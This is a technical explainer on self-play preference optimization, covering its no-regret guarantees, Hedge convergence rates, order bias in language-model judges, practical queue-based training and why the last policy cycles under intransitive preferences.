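The rest of the proof is an older argument by Freund and Schapire about pairs of no-regret learners. In every round, one learner's loss is the negative of the other's, so the losses cancel when the two regrets are added. Only the terms for the best fixed choices remain, and dividing their sum by T gives the two-sided gap. Each learner's regret is at most Reg(T), hence the factor of 2.

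A shorter argument needs no imaginary opponent. The learner's own loss in round t is −P(p_t, p_t), which is zero because every policy ties with itself. Its regret is therefore zero minus the total loss of the best fixed policy:

regret = max over x of [P(x, p_1) + … + P(x, p_T)] = T × max over x of P(x, p̄).

The last step holds because the result against a mixture is the average of the results against its parts. The largest margin by which any policy beats p̄ therefore equals the regret per round, which is at most Reg(T)/T. By antisymmetry, the worst result of p̄ against any policy is the negative of that margin, so the two-sided gap is at most 2·Reg(T)/T.

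If the regret per round is 0.05, no rival beats the average policy in more than 52.5% of comparisons. The learner's own losses don't show whether it is making progress. A learner that plays rock in every round always ties with itself, so its loss is always zero, but paper would have won every time, so its regret over T rounds is T. A learner that cycles through rock, paper and scissors also has zero loss in every round, but its regret returns to zero after every third round. Anyone who trains a policy this way therefore needs an outside opponent to see whether it is improving.

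The rate depends on the algorithm. Hedge starts with equal probabilities for N options. After each round it multiplies each probability by e^(η × reward), where η is the learning rate, and rescales. With the constants that Swamy and colleagues use, the two-sided gap is at most

8 × √(ln N / T).

The bound falls to 0.1 after about 14,700 rounds with ten options and about 88,000 rounds with a million. The increase is only sixfold because the number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of N, the number of options.

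### When the judge favours the first item

Both proofs depend on antisymmetry, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues call reciprocity and write as w(A, B) = 1 − w(B, A). It fails whenever the order in which two options are presented affects which one is preferred. Ailon and colleagues mention, for example, that people may favour whatever appears at the top of a list. Two learners playing each other could in principle allow for this bias, since each could learn what works in its own position, but a single learner cannot unless someone removes the bias first.

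Language models that act as judges can have a strong order bias. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, showed three open-weight models pairs of images in both orders and recorded how often the preferred image changed:

| Judge | Pairs with contradictory verdicts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.1% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 25.5% | 65.8% |

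A judge that tossed a coin each time would contradict itself on half the pairs. Accuracy alone can hide these contradictions. Qwen3.5-9B was right about equally often in the two orders (51.3% and 51.5%). These models are fairly small or old, so the figures don't show how the strongest current judges behave.

To see what order bias does to the theorem, let J(x, y) be the verdict when x comes first, on the same scale as P. Any such J splits into two parts:

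- a fair part, ½ × [J(x, y) − J(y, x)], which is antisymmetric
- an order bias, ½ × [J(x, y) + J(y, x)], which stays the same when x and y trade places

If the candidate always comes first and the policy's other sample second, a position bias that is equal for all pairs adds the same amount to every reward. This doesn't affect regret, which depends only on differences between rewards. But a bias that varies from pair to pair can make the learner settle on the worse response. For example, a judge might prefer A to B by 0.1 without the bias, which adds 0.4 between similar responses and 0.2 between different ones. If the policy always produces B, another B gets a reward of 0.4, while A gets only 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The learner keeps producing B and has no regret according to this judge, although A is better. More generally, the margin by which a rival can beat the average policy may exceed the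 theorem's bound by as much as the bias varies.

Asking for each comparison in both orders and using only the fair part fixes this. The fair part is antisymmetric by construction, so the theorem holds again when it replaces P. But asking twice doubles the number of judgments, which is already large. Bai and colleagues point out that comparing all pairs in a group of G candidates takes G(G − 1)/2 judgments. For groups of 24, a size they use to train several image generators, that is 276 judgments, or 552 in both orders, while a reward model needs only 24. Asking once in a random order avoids the doubling and gives the fair part on average, but it makes each judgment noisier.

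Symmetry does not make a judge accurate, though. When a judge only names a winner, asking in both orders turns each contradictory pair into a tie, so more than half of Qwen3.5-9B's verdicts would be uninformative ties. Each contradictory pair counts as half right in the average accuracy, so the table implies that the consistent verdicts were right about 53% of the time for Qwen3.5-9B and about 71% for the other two.

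### Mixtures and memory

The theorem is about the average policy, which may behave unlike any single policy from training. For example, a learner that cycles through rock, paper and scissors never plays the even mixture to which the theorem applies. The simplest way to use the average is to store all T policies and draw one at the start of each episode. The convexity assumption is meant to ensure that a single policy can reproduce the mixture, which would make this storage unnecessary.

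In tasks with more than one step, a single policy cannot always reproduce a mixture of policies, because the paper defines a policy as a rule that depends only on the current state. Suppose one policy goes left twice, another goes right twice, and the state does not record the first move. An even mixture of the two produces only left-left or right-right. A single policy that goes left half the time at each step also produces left-right and right-left, a quarter of the time each. The paper's proof for multi-step tasks avoids this problem by letting the policy depend on the whole history. Language models already meet this condition because their state includes all the text so far. The practical version of SPO keeps one of the trained policies instead of the average, which matters most when preferences are cyclic.

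### Which algorithms are no-regret

The losses in SPO change with the learner's own policy, so a guarantee that covers only fixed average rewards is not enough. Hedge and gradient descent directly on the probabilities are both no-regret even when the losses change in this way.

For tasks with several steps, Swamy and colleagues run a separate copy of Hedge for every possible history. Each copy treats the expected final result of an action as its reward. The overall regret is then at most the number of steps, H, times the largest regret of any copy. With |A| actions available at each step, the two-sided gap is at most

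8H × √(ln |A| / T).

The bound does not depend on the number of policies, which would be enormous. Even so, with 100 steps and four actions, the bound takes about 89 million rounds to reach 0.1, and every round updates every history. The result shows that the method is sound in principle, but it does not provide a practical way to train a robot.

In practice, a neural network replaces the table of histories, and standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms replace Hedge. The justification is that these algorithms resemble Hedge. For some ways of representing a policy, an algorithm called natural policy gradient makes exactly the Hedge update at each state. Two popular algorithms, TRPO and PPO, were explicitly designed to approximate natural policy gradient. A third, SAC, also resembles the Hedge-based procedure. Swamy and colleagues call such algorithms reasonable approximations, but they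 do not prove that any of them has low regret with a neural network. The equation in the shorter proof holds for any learner, so if a deep learner's regret stays high, some rival beats its average policy by exactly the regret per round. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

Human raters cannot answer after every small update, so SPO can freeze the policy, collect a batch of comparisons and then update on the whole batch. According to the paper, this preserves the no-regret property as long as the batch size stays below the order of √T.

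### Learning from single comparisons

The main theorem also assumes that the learner has feedback on how every policy would do against the current one. In practice, the learner gets the result of one comparison at a time. Swamy and colleagues extend the proof to this case for a finite set of policies.

In each round, the learner draws two policies x and y from p_t and observes P(x, y). It then estimates the losses as follows:

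- for x, −P(x, y) / p_t(x)
- for y, P(x, y) / p_t(y)
- for every other policy, 0

Dividing by the probability corrects for how often each policy comes up. If the learner draws a policy one time in ten, its result is multiplied by ten whenever it appears, so the estimate is right on average. Because of antisymmetry, the estimates based on x and those based on y have the same average, so the learner can combine them with any fixed weights that add up to 1. The learner also occasionally picks a policy uniformly at random, so it keeps trying the unlikely ones.

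With Hedge, the error still shrinks like 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors. The constant is worse because the learner has to try each policy to learn about it, so the constant grows faster than logarithmically with N. A single vote of 1 or −1 can replace P(x, y) because it has the same average. Swamy and colleagues expect similar arguments to work for many other no-regret algorithms but do not prove a general result.

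### A faster rate when one policy is clearly best

A method built for cycles might waste time on problems that have a plain winner. Swamy and colleagues show that SPO with Hedge is faster in such cases, under two conditions. One policy, x*, must beat every other by at least a gap Δ, and no two of the others may differ by more than Δ. The error after T rounds is then at most

(1 + 2N × ln T) / (Δ × T),

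which shrinks almost like 1/T instead of 1/√T.

The conditions ensure that x* does at least as well as any rival against every opponent. Against a policy other than x*, x* wins by at least Δ, while the rival wins by at most Δ. Against x*, x* ties and the rival loses by at least Δ. Hedge therefore never makes another policy more likely than x*, so x* always has a probability of at least 1/N. As a result, its lead in total reward grows by at least Δ/(2N) in every round, and Hedge shrinks the probability of every other policy exponentially. With η = 1, each of the other policies has a probability below 1/T after about (2N/Δ) × ln T rounds, and the regret almost stops growing.

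With ten policies and a gap of 0.2, where x* wins at least 60% of its comparisons, the bounds are:

| Rounds | Fast bound | General bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.093 | 0.121 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.012 |

This comparison makes the fast bound look better than it is, because the general bound is for the two-sided gap, while the proof of the fast one limits only the regret per round, which is half of that gap. Doubling the fast bound to cover the whole gap gives 0.185 after 10,000 rounds, which is worse than the general bound, and 0.0028 after a million, which is still more than four times better. The bounds also need different learning rates, η = 1 for the fast one and a rate that shrinks as T grows for the general one, so neither setting gives both guarantees.

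The fast bound also grows in proportion to N. With a million policies and the same gap, it takes about 2.1 billion rounds to fall to 0.1, compared with 88,000 for the general bound. The fast bound is therefore of no practical use for language models, which can produce far more than a million responses.

The paper also states the result for a group of good policies that all beat the rest by Δ and differ from one another by less than Δ/2. The proof of this version counts only the probability that Hedge gives to policies outside the group. If policies in the group beat each other in a cycle, the learner can incur more regret among them, so the result is established only for a single best policy.

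Swamy and colleagues also say that SPO is fast whenever a reward function explains the preferences, but their conditions do not cover all such cases. With Bradley-Terry scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the best option beats the second 73% of the time, but the second beats the last 88% of the time, so the others differ by more than the allowed Δ. The proof still works because it uses this limit only to show that x* does at least as well as any rival against every opponent. This is always true with Bradley-Terry scores, since a higher score gives an option a better chance against any opponent. The fast rate therefore applies to these preferences too, with Δ equal to the margin by which the best option beats the second.

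## The win rate against one's own samples as a reward

Reinforcement learning algorithms need a number for each trajectory, and the single-player theorem supplies one. A trajectory's loss in round t is the negative of its average result against the current policy, so its reward is

r_t(x) = average of P(x, y) over trajectories y drawn from the policy p_t.

A trajectory's reward is 1 if it beats everything the policy currently produces, 0 if it wins as often as it loses, and −1 if it always loses.

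### A reward model that moves with the policy

Swamy and colleagues describe r_t as a policy-dependent reward model. Within one round it resembles an ordinary reward model, since it gives each trajectory a score and so ranks them in a single order. But that order can change when the policy changes. If a policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, the rewards are 0.3 for paper, −0.1 for rock and −0.2 for scissors, so training makes paper more common. Once the policy plays paper 50% of the time, rock 30% and scissors 20%, scissors has the highest reward at 0.2, and rock has the lowest at −0.3. Scissors has moved from last to first, which could not happen if the scores were fixed.

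If the preferences do come from scores, the win rate ranks samples in the same order as the scores and changes only the distances between them. Swamy and colleagues compare the effect to a curriculum. Beginners who play against equals win about half the time and can see which attempts went better, which they couldn't learn from losing every game to a champion.

The reward ignores how large a win is when a comparison reports only the winner. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, proves that if the better of two trajectories always wins, the average result depends only on rank. A trajectory that is better than m of the others in a group of n has an average of

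(2m − (n − 1)) / (n − 1).

In a group of four, the averages are therefore 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1, however close or far apart the trajectories are. Evolution strategies, an older family of optimisation methods, already used centred ranks of this kind.

When the win rate is the reward, the scale of the underlying reward no longer matters. Yu tested this on a problem with five options whose rewards were multiplied by 1,000. Learning from comparisons ended on the best option in all 20 runs, while learning from the raw rewards ended on it in 14. However, GRPO, a common algorithm that rescales rewards within each group, also succeeded in all 20, so comparisons are not the only way to handle badly scaled rewards.

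### Hedge at every history

The theoretical version of SPO, with its copy of Hedge at every possible history, starts with all actions equally likely. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute r_t for every trajectory.
2. For each history and action, compute Q, the average reward of the complete trajectories that follow if the current policy makes the remaining choices.
3. Subtract the policy's average Q at that history, which leaves the advantage of each action.
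4. Multiply each action's probability by e^(η × advantage) and rescale.

After T rounds, the algorithm returns an equal mixture of the T policies. The subtraction in step 3 has no effect here because it multiplies the weight of every action at a history by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels.

The factor H in the bound on the two-sided gap, 8H × √(ln|A| / T), comes from the performance difference lemma, a standard identity that splits the difference between two policies' expected rewards into H terms, one per step. Each term measures how much better one policy's choice of action is at that step.

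To bring the gap down to ε, the bound requires

T = 64 × H² × ln|A| / ε².

With 1,000 steps, ten actions and ε = 0.1, the bound requires about 15 billion rounds. The gap cannot exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative for about the first 37 million rounds. Even one round would be impossible in practice, because ten actions per step produce at least 10^999 different histories before the last step.

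A different learning rule, the optimistic update, can reduce the number of rounds. In *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) replace the current reward r_t with 2r_t − r_(t−1), which amounts to guessing that the reward will change again by as much as it just did. The number of updates needed then grows with H/ε instead of H²/ε², and they prove that one player is still enough. In ten small random gridworlds, the optimistic version came very close to equilibrium after 100 updates, while the ordinary version needed 2,000. Their judge compares the two players after every step, which is more feedback than SPO assumes.

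The optimistic bound also contains ln(1/d), where d is the smallest probability with which the starting policy reaches any state and action. For a language model, the state is the whole text so far, so d shrinks exponentially with length and ln(1/d) adds another factor of H, but the improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε remains. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) builds a self-play method for language models on the same idea.

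### The practical algorithm

The practical version replaces the table of histories with a neural network, and the exact average over the policy with a queue of B recent trajectories:

1. Choose a starting policy and fill the queue with B of its trajectories.
2. Sample one new trajectory from the current policy.
3. Compare it with every trajectory in the queue. The average of the B results is its reward.
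4. Divide the reward by the number of steps, H, and give each step an equal share.
5. Pass the steps and their rewards to a standard algorithm such as PPO or SAC, which updates the policy.
6. Remove the oldest trajectory from the queue and add the new one.
7. Repeat from step 2, and at the end return whichever policy did best on validation data.

Only steps 3, 4 and 6 differ from ordinary reinforcement learning, so SPO is easy to add to existing code. The equal shares in step 4 add up to the original reward, so they do not change which policies are best. Yu's first attempt to reproduce SPO gave the whole score at the final step and failed on CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. Yu then switched to the published design, which uses equal shares and a queue of recent trajectories.

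A longer queue makes the reward less noisy, but it also makes the policy compete against older and possibly weaker versions of itself, while the theorem assumes that it competes against its current version. If every comparison is a win or a loss and the opponents are evenly matched, the reward has a standard error of 1/√B, where B is the length of the queue. This is about 0.32 for a queue of 10, 0.1 for 100 and 0.03 for 1,000. Swamy and colleagues used queues of 10 for tasks with non-Markovian preferences, 100 for tasks with a hidden reward, where they expected more noise, and 1,000 for a small problem with three options.

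Step 7 does not define "best". A hidden reward can rank the candidates if it determines the preferences, but if the preferences are cyclic, the ranking depends on which opponents the validation includes.

### Several responses to one prompt

Swamy and colleagues give a second practical version for language models. It samples k ≥ 2 responses to the same prompt and scores each by its average result against the other k − 1. A shared queue does not work here because comparing answers to different prompts makes little sense.

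Suppose that a model produces four responses. A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A:

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/3 |
| **B** | −1 | | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| **C** | −1 | −1 | | 1 | −1/3 |
| **D** | 1 | −1 | −1 | | −1/3 |

Six comparisons fill the table, since each result also gives the value of the opposite cell. The scores always add up to zero. A and B get the same score although A beats B, and D gets a low score although it beats A.

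The first update moves D's probability in the wrong direction. The minimax winner for these four responses plays A, B and D a third of the time each and never plays C, because B does at least as well as C against every opponent. But C and D have the same score when all four responses start at 25%, so one Hedge update with η = 1 lowers both to 19% and raises A and B to 31% each. Against this new policy, the exact rewards are 0.31 for A, 0.07 for B, −0.43 for C and −0.19 for D. D now does better than C because A, which D beats, has become more common.

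For a single response to a prompt, the theoretical algorithm is Hedge applied to whole responses, so each step multiplies a response's probability by an exponential of its reward. The ideal solution of RLHF applies the same kind of update to the starting policy, but only once and with fixed scores. SPO takes many small steps and recomputes the reward before each one.

Yu proves that a response's average result against the k − 1 others equals r_t in expectation, so a small group makes the reward noisier but doesn't bias it. Two responses are enough, with the winner getting 1 and the loser −1. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that self-play with pairs is equivalent to a known noise-reduction method that compares each sample with the rest of its group.

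The resulting policy gradient points in the direction that most improves the win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy. The copy must stay frozen because if both policies changed together, the win rate would stay at one half and the gradient would be zero.

The reward also depends on variety among the samples. If all k responses are equally good, every comparison is a tie and no response gets any reward. Yu shows that when each response has a fixed quality, learning stops only in this situation. A policy that produces only equally mediocre responses is unstable, because if it gives a little probability to a better one, that probability grows. But the policy first has to produce the better response, and the reward doesn't help it do that.

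### Measuring progress

A policy's average reward against itself is always zero, so the training average cannot show progress. With a queue, the average can differ from zero because the opponents are slightly older. A positive average then means that the policy beats its recent versions, but a learner that cycles through rock, paper and scissors also does this without improving overall.

*Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which rewards a language model based on tournaments among its own responses, warns against using the reward curve to judge convergence. It uses the training reward only to check that the reward computation works normally, and measures quality with separate evaluations.

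Designers of game-playing agents have the same problem. Unity's *ELO Rating System*, a manual page for a software kit for training such agents, notes that the reward in a competitive game depends on the opponent's skill. It recommends Elo ratings, which should rise steadily if training goes well. But Elo gives each player a single score, much like the Bradley-Terry formula, so it cannot represent cycles. The rock-paper-scissors learner would keep gaining points by beating its recent versions.

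A more reliable measure is exploitability, the margin by which the best possible opponent beats the policy. Wu and colleagues could compute it in their gridworlds because these had at most 100 states. For a large neural network, finding the best opponent is a separate training problem, so testing against a fixed set of outside opponents is more practical, although it can miss weaknesses that none of them exploits.

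### Judging samples of similar quality

Comparing a policy only with itself also makes judging harder, since the samples are usually about equally good. Yu ran into this problem while training a simulated lunar lander to touch down on the left half of its pad. The training used Yu's own method, which compares trajectories at several points in an episode instead of once, but likewise rewards each trajectory for beating the policy's other samples. A small language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, judged text descriptions of the flights.

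Before training, the judge preferred the left landing in 98% of pairs with one landing on each side. Yet all five training runs failed, with a crash in every episode. An untrained lander almost always crashes, so the judge had to compare one crash with another. The descriptions left out the speeds and leg contacts that would have shown which crash was closer to a landing.

Yu added this information and trained again. In every run, at least 97% of the flights that did not crash ended on the left. But only 27% of all flights landed, compared with 92% with a perfect judge. The language model was still close to chance on crashes of nearly equal quality, with 53% accuracy. A judge that does well on obvious differences may therefore be of little use at the start of training, so the best test is to try it on samples from the untrained policy.

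### Stale rewards

SAC learns from a replay buffer, which stores past steps and their rewards for repeated use. SPO scores each trajectory only once, when it is new. Suppose an early trajectory wins 80% of its comparisons and gets a reward of 0.6. After the policy improves, the same trajectory might lose most comparisons, but SAC would keep learning from the old reward.

A reward model that changes during training causes the same difficulty. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, solved it by recalculating every reward in the buffer whenever the model changed, which clearly improved learning on a task with a four-legged walking robot. Recalculating rewards with a reward model requires no new judgments, but SPO generally needs new comparisons to update its rewards.

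Swamy and colleagues instead cut the buffer from a million steps to 100,000 when they used a queue of 100 trajectories. With episodes of 1,000 steps, the smaller buffer keeps only the last 100 episodes, the same span as the queue. The drawback is that SAC can reuse less of its experience, and this reuse is its main advantage over algorithms such as PPO. PPO discards its data after each update, so only the queue can go stale.

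Some of the recalculation could be done without extra comparisons. When SPO compares a new trajectory with the 100 in the queue, antisymmetry also gives the result for each older trajectory against the new one. The published algorithm does not use these results.

### Human raters

If people make the comparisons, they have to work in batches while the policy stays fixed. The theorem's guarantee depends on the number of updates, so large batches weaken it. With ten options and full feedback, the general Hedge bound is 0.012 after a million updates. Batches of 1,000 would reduce this to 1,000 updates and raise the bound to 0.38. Larger batches make each update less noisy, but that does not improve this bound, which already assumes exact rewards.

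The number of judgments is a bigger obstacle. In the experiments with a hidden reward, SPO used about a million comparisons. If each took a person five seconds, that would be almost 1,400 hours. Lee and colleagues needed at most an hour of human time to teach simulated robots new behaviours. Their raters watched one-second clips, and 50 comparisons were enough to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip. With 1,400 comparisons made by a program instead of people, their method matched SAC trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks.

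A reward model can apply what it learns from one comparison to many other trajectories, whereas SPO uses each comparison to score only one new trajectory. Lee and colleagues also needed fewer judgments because they let the robot explore before training and chose informative pairs. Swamy and colleagues did not try to reduce the number of comparisons, so a million is not the minimum that SPO needs. They suggest that a preference model could be trained on a fixed set of human judgments, and SPO could query the model instead. Errors in the preference model would then affect the policy, much as errors in a reward model do.

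### How the experiments were set up

Swamy and colleagues tested neither the preference model nor the version with prompts. In all their experiments, a short program makes the comparisons, so SPO can use as many as it needs. Most of the tasks involve simulated robots, and the smallest is a choice among three options. Depending on what is being tested, the program may choose the trajectory with the higher hidden reward, reverse some choices at random, impose a condition on part of the episode or follow a cycle. The results are easy to interpret because the true preferences are known exactly, but they give no direct evidence about human judgments.

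The rival method learns a Markovian reward model, which scores each step from the current state and action alone. A trajectory's score is the sum of its steps' scores, and the model learns from comparisons of whole trajectories using the Bradley-Terry formula. Both methods use the same optimiser, SAC for the robots and PPO for the three options, and policy networks of the same size.

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model is often trained once and then fixed. Here it can be trained on new comparisons throughout training, and in the robot tasks it is updated after every 256 policy updates. Its current version also recalculates the rewards of the stored steps that SAC uses. This makes it a stronger baseline than a fixed reward model and quite similar to SPO, whose scores also change with the policy. The comparison mainly tests whether a learned model helps when judgments are easy to obtain.

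The reward model lacks several features that Lee and colleagues used to reduce the number of judgments needed, such as averaging several models and choosing informative pairs. Swamy and colleagues left these out because they wanted to compare the two kinds of feedback, not the number of queries. Their plots show performance against simulator steps, and in the hidden-reward tasks the reward model used about 2.5 million comparisons, while SPO used one million. They ran the robot experiments with ten random seeds.

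## Intransitive preferences: the average policy and the last policy

For cyclic preferences, SPO's guarantee covers only the average policy, which is an equal mixture of all policies so far. As training goes on, the margin by which the best rival beats this mixture falls to zero, so the mixture approaches the minimax winner if there is only one. The last policy has no such guarantee and can be far from the winner. Swamy and colleagues tested the claim on a small choice problem and a simulated robot.

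### Three options with a known winner

The choice problem uses the weighted cycle, in which A beats B by a margin c, B beats C by a, and C beats A by b, so the exact winner plays A, B and C in the proportions a : b : c. Swamy and colleagues imagine a population split into three groups of raters. A fraction a prefers B to C, a fraction b prefers C to A, and a fraction c prefers A to B, with each group indifferent between the other pairs. Raters with complete rankings produce the same margins if a fraction (1 − b)/2 ranks the options ABC, (1 − c)/2 ranks them BCA, and (1 − a)/2 ranks them CAB.

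Swamy and colleagues used SPO to train a small network with PPO for 50 million steps on each of several sets of margins. They report the average policy, meaning how often the network chose each option over the whole run. It came very close to the exact winner across the range of margins. This is useful evidence because nobody has proved that PPO with a neural network has low regret.

The run with a reward model ended with a policy that chose one option almost every time. PPO can include a bonus for randomness, and Swamy and colleagues made this bonus 100 times as large for the reward-model run as for SPO. With a smaller bonus and less frequent updates to the reward model, the policy settled too early on an arbitrary option. In principle, a reward model updated often enough on the policy's latest samples should change along with the policy, much as SPO's reward does, and the average policy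 could then be correct. But when Swamy and colleagues updated the reward model more often than once every 16 policy updates, training became unstable. The experiment therefore shows that this setup fails on cycles, but a more stable way of updating the reward model might still work.

The shares cover the whole run, so they don't show whether the final network was near the winner. A network that spent long stretches on A, then on B, then on C would produce the same result.

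### A robot that walks in circles

The second test uses Ant, a four-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Preferences depend only on the robot's position at the end of an episode. A trajectory loses to any other that ends in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it, as seen from the origin, so the preferences run in a circle. Distance from the origin also counts, up to a radius of 10, with 30% of the weight. Swamy and colleagues added the distance term because a robot close to the origin can change its angle with a single step, which makes the angle hard to control.

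They could not compute the exact winner for this task. But the rule treats all directions alike, so an even spread over all directions, at a radius of at least 10, should be a minimax winner. Eight equally likely points 45 degrees apart are another, because they also tie with every position at that radius. Each position has as many points in the slice behind it as in the slice ahead.

The plots show the robot's final position once every 100,000 steps. Swamy and colleagues found that this position repeatedly traced full circles with a radius of about 10 in all ten random seeds, so on average the robot does what the symmetry argument predicts. The plots also suggest that each individual policy heads mostly for one place and loses to a rival that aims for the slice ahead. The paper's only evidence of how close the average came to the winner is the shape of this path. Training a rival against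 the stored mixture would have measured the gap.

In the published code for these preferences, a trajectory that ends beyond radius 10 scores 0.3 against itself. An antisymmetric P must give 0, so the one-player theorem does not strictly apply. This probably matters little here, because the best reply to a robot that heads for one spot is still to head for the slice ahead of that spot.

### Why the last policy keeps moving

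For Hedge, a short calculation shows that the circling is no accident. In each round, the new probability of option x is

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) × e^(η·r_t(x)) / Z_t,

where Z_t is the average of e^(η·r_t) over options drawn from p_t. Let p* be a minimax winner that uses every option, and measure the learner's distance from it by

KL(p*, p_t) = sum over all x of p*(x) × ln(p*(x) / p_t(x)).

Substituting the update into this formula gives the change in one round:

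KL(p*, p_(t+1)) − KL(p*, p_t) = ln Z_t − η × (average of r_t under p*).

A winner that uses every option ties with every option, so the average of r_t under p* is zero and the last term disappears. The average of r_t under p_t is also zero, because every policy ties with itself. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), so Z_t is at least e^0 = 1 and its logarithm is at least 0. The distance therefore never shrinks, and it stays the same only if all options have the same reward, in which case p_t is already a minimax winner.

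In rock-paper-scissors with η = 1, a learner that starts at 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors moves as follows:

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | KL(p*, p_t) | Best rival's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.070 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 44.3% | 39.7% | 16.0% | 0.091 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 34.0% | 51.1% | 14.9% | 0.120 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 22.9% | 60.0% | 17.1% | 0.151 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 14.5% | 61.6% | 24.0% | 0.184 | 0.47 |
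| 5 | 9.5% | 53.6% | 36.8% | 0.226 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 7.6% | 38.5% | 54.0% | 0.285 | 0.31 |

The favourite changes from rock to paper to scissors, and the distance from the even mixture grows in every round, but the best rival's margin goes up and down. The margin falls over the first two rounds, so someone who watched only this number would think training was going well.

A smaller learning rate slows the spiral but does not reverse it. Each round adds at most η²/2 to the distance. If η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, as in the general Hedge bound, the total increase over T rounds stays below a constant, and the policy circles the winner at a roughly steady distance. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) credits Bailey and Piliouras (2018) with proving the general result that the last policy of Hedge diverges in zero-sum games even though the average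 converges.

If the winner leaves out some options, the distance can shrink while the learner still plays options that the winner beats. This is how Hedge finds a Condorcet winner. Once the learner has almost stopped playing the options that the winner leaves out, the argument applies to the remaining ones.

The queue in practical SPO makes the circling worse. A policy moving around a cycle usually beats the slightly older versions in the queue, so its average reward is above zero. By Jensen's inequality, its distance from the winner grows by at least η times that average. The randomness bonus counters this by pulling the policy towards an even mixture. That helps if the winner is even, but otherwise the even mixture is the wrong target.

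### Keeping a mixture or a single checkpoint

The direct way to use the theorem is to store every policy and draw one per episode. This takes little storage for a small robot controller, but a language model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 saved versions would need about 14 terabytes. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, describe storing and running all the past versions of a language model as prohibitive.

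A well-chosen set of policies could be much smaller than the full mixture. In the Ant task, eight policies saved at 45-degree intervals during one sweep would tie with every position, just as the full mixture does. But choosing them requires knowing what the cycle looks like, which is harder with text. Averaging the weights of the saved networks can't replace the mixture, because the resulting network may not behave like a mixture of the originals. Another option is to train one network to imitate samples from the whole mixture, but this adds a training stage with its own errors.

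Most developers would rather keep one checkpoint, so practical SPO returns the policy that did best on validation data. With cyclic preferences, this can select a policy that loses to other opponents. In the table above, if the validation opponents always played rock, the policy from round 3 would look best because it beats rock by 0.43. But it loses to scissors by 0.37, which is a larger loss than the starting policy has against any opponent. The first checkpoint of such a run is the best one as measured by KL.

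This problem is serious only when a strong cycle includes the best options. If a three-option cycle comes from combining consistent rankings and its margins are equal, each margin is at most 1/3, so even a policy that always gives the same answer wins at least a third of its comparisons against its strongest rival. If there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other, cycles among the remaining options don't prevent Hedge from settling on it.

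### Optimism, the paper's own answer

In a footnote about the last policy, Swamy and colleagues suggest using optimistic mirror descent as the no-regret algorithm and applying a 2017 result by Daskalakis and colleagues. Optimistic mirror descent is a family of algorithms that use the optimistic reward 2r_t − r_(t−1) but differ in how they measure the distance between policies. Squared distance gives optimistic gradient descent, and KL divergence gives an optimistic version of Hedge.

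The suggestion works in rock-paper-scissors. Near the even mixture, with η = 0.5, ordinary Hedge multiplies the distance from the mixture by about 1.04 each round, while optimistic Hedge multiplies it by about 0.95. After 100 rounds of optimistic Hedge, less than 1% of the original distance remains.

Later work found games in which optimistic Hedge is extremely slow. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (2024) introduced a family of these with only two options per player. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games*, studied the family further. The first player's losses are

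| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 |

where δ is a small positive number. In equilibrium, the first player chooses row 2 with probability δ/(1 + δ), so about 1% of the time if δ = 0.01. Some round after roughly 1/δ rounds or later, optimistic Hedge still has a policy pair with a large gap, and that gap does not get smaller as δ does. However long someone plans to train, there is a game in which the last policy is still bad at about that time. A likely reason is that Hedge adds up all past rewards, so an option with a long bad record needs a long good one to recover.

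This table is not antisymmetric, so it is not a preference function. But letting each option specify both a row and a column turns any zero-sum game into a preference function. Comparing two options then means playing the original game twice, with the roles swapped, and P is half the difference between their payoffs. If a single optimistic Hedge learner starts with equal probabilities on the four options, its row and column probabilities change exactly as the two original players' would at half the learning rate. The slow cases therefore also exist among preference functions.

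Picking a checkpoint at random does not reliably avoid the bad policies. Cai, Farina and colleagues prove that these policies come in long blocks, so the average gap over all rounds can fall as slowly as 1/ln T. Some checkpoints are still good. In games with two options per player and an equilibrium that uses both, the smallest gap reached by round T falls at least as fast as T^(−1/6). But finding the best checkpoint requires measuring how badly each one loses to its best opponent.

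The footnote's claim about the long run still holds in many games. When there is a single equilibrium, optimistic Hedge converges to it, eventually at an exponential rate. But in the earlier bound that Cai, Farina and colleagues cite, the number of rounds grows at least like e^(1/δ), where δ is now the smallest probability that the equilibrium gives to an option it uses. For δ = 0.01, e^(1/δ) is more than 10^43. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and Du, 2025) improves this dependence exponentially for preference games, provided that some equilibrium uses every option. A language model's possible responses include a lot of gibberish, so a minimax winner that uses all of them is implausible.

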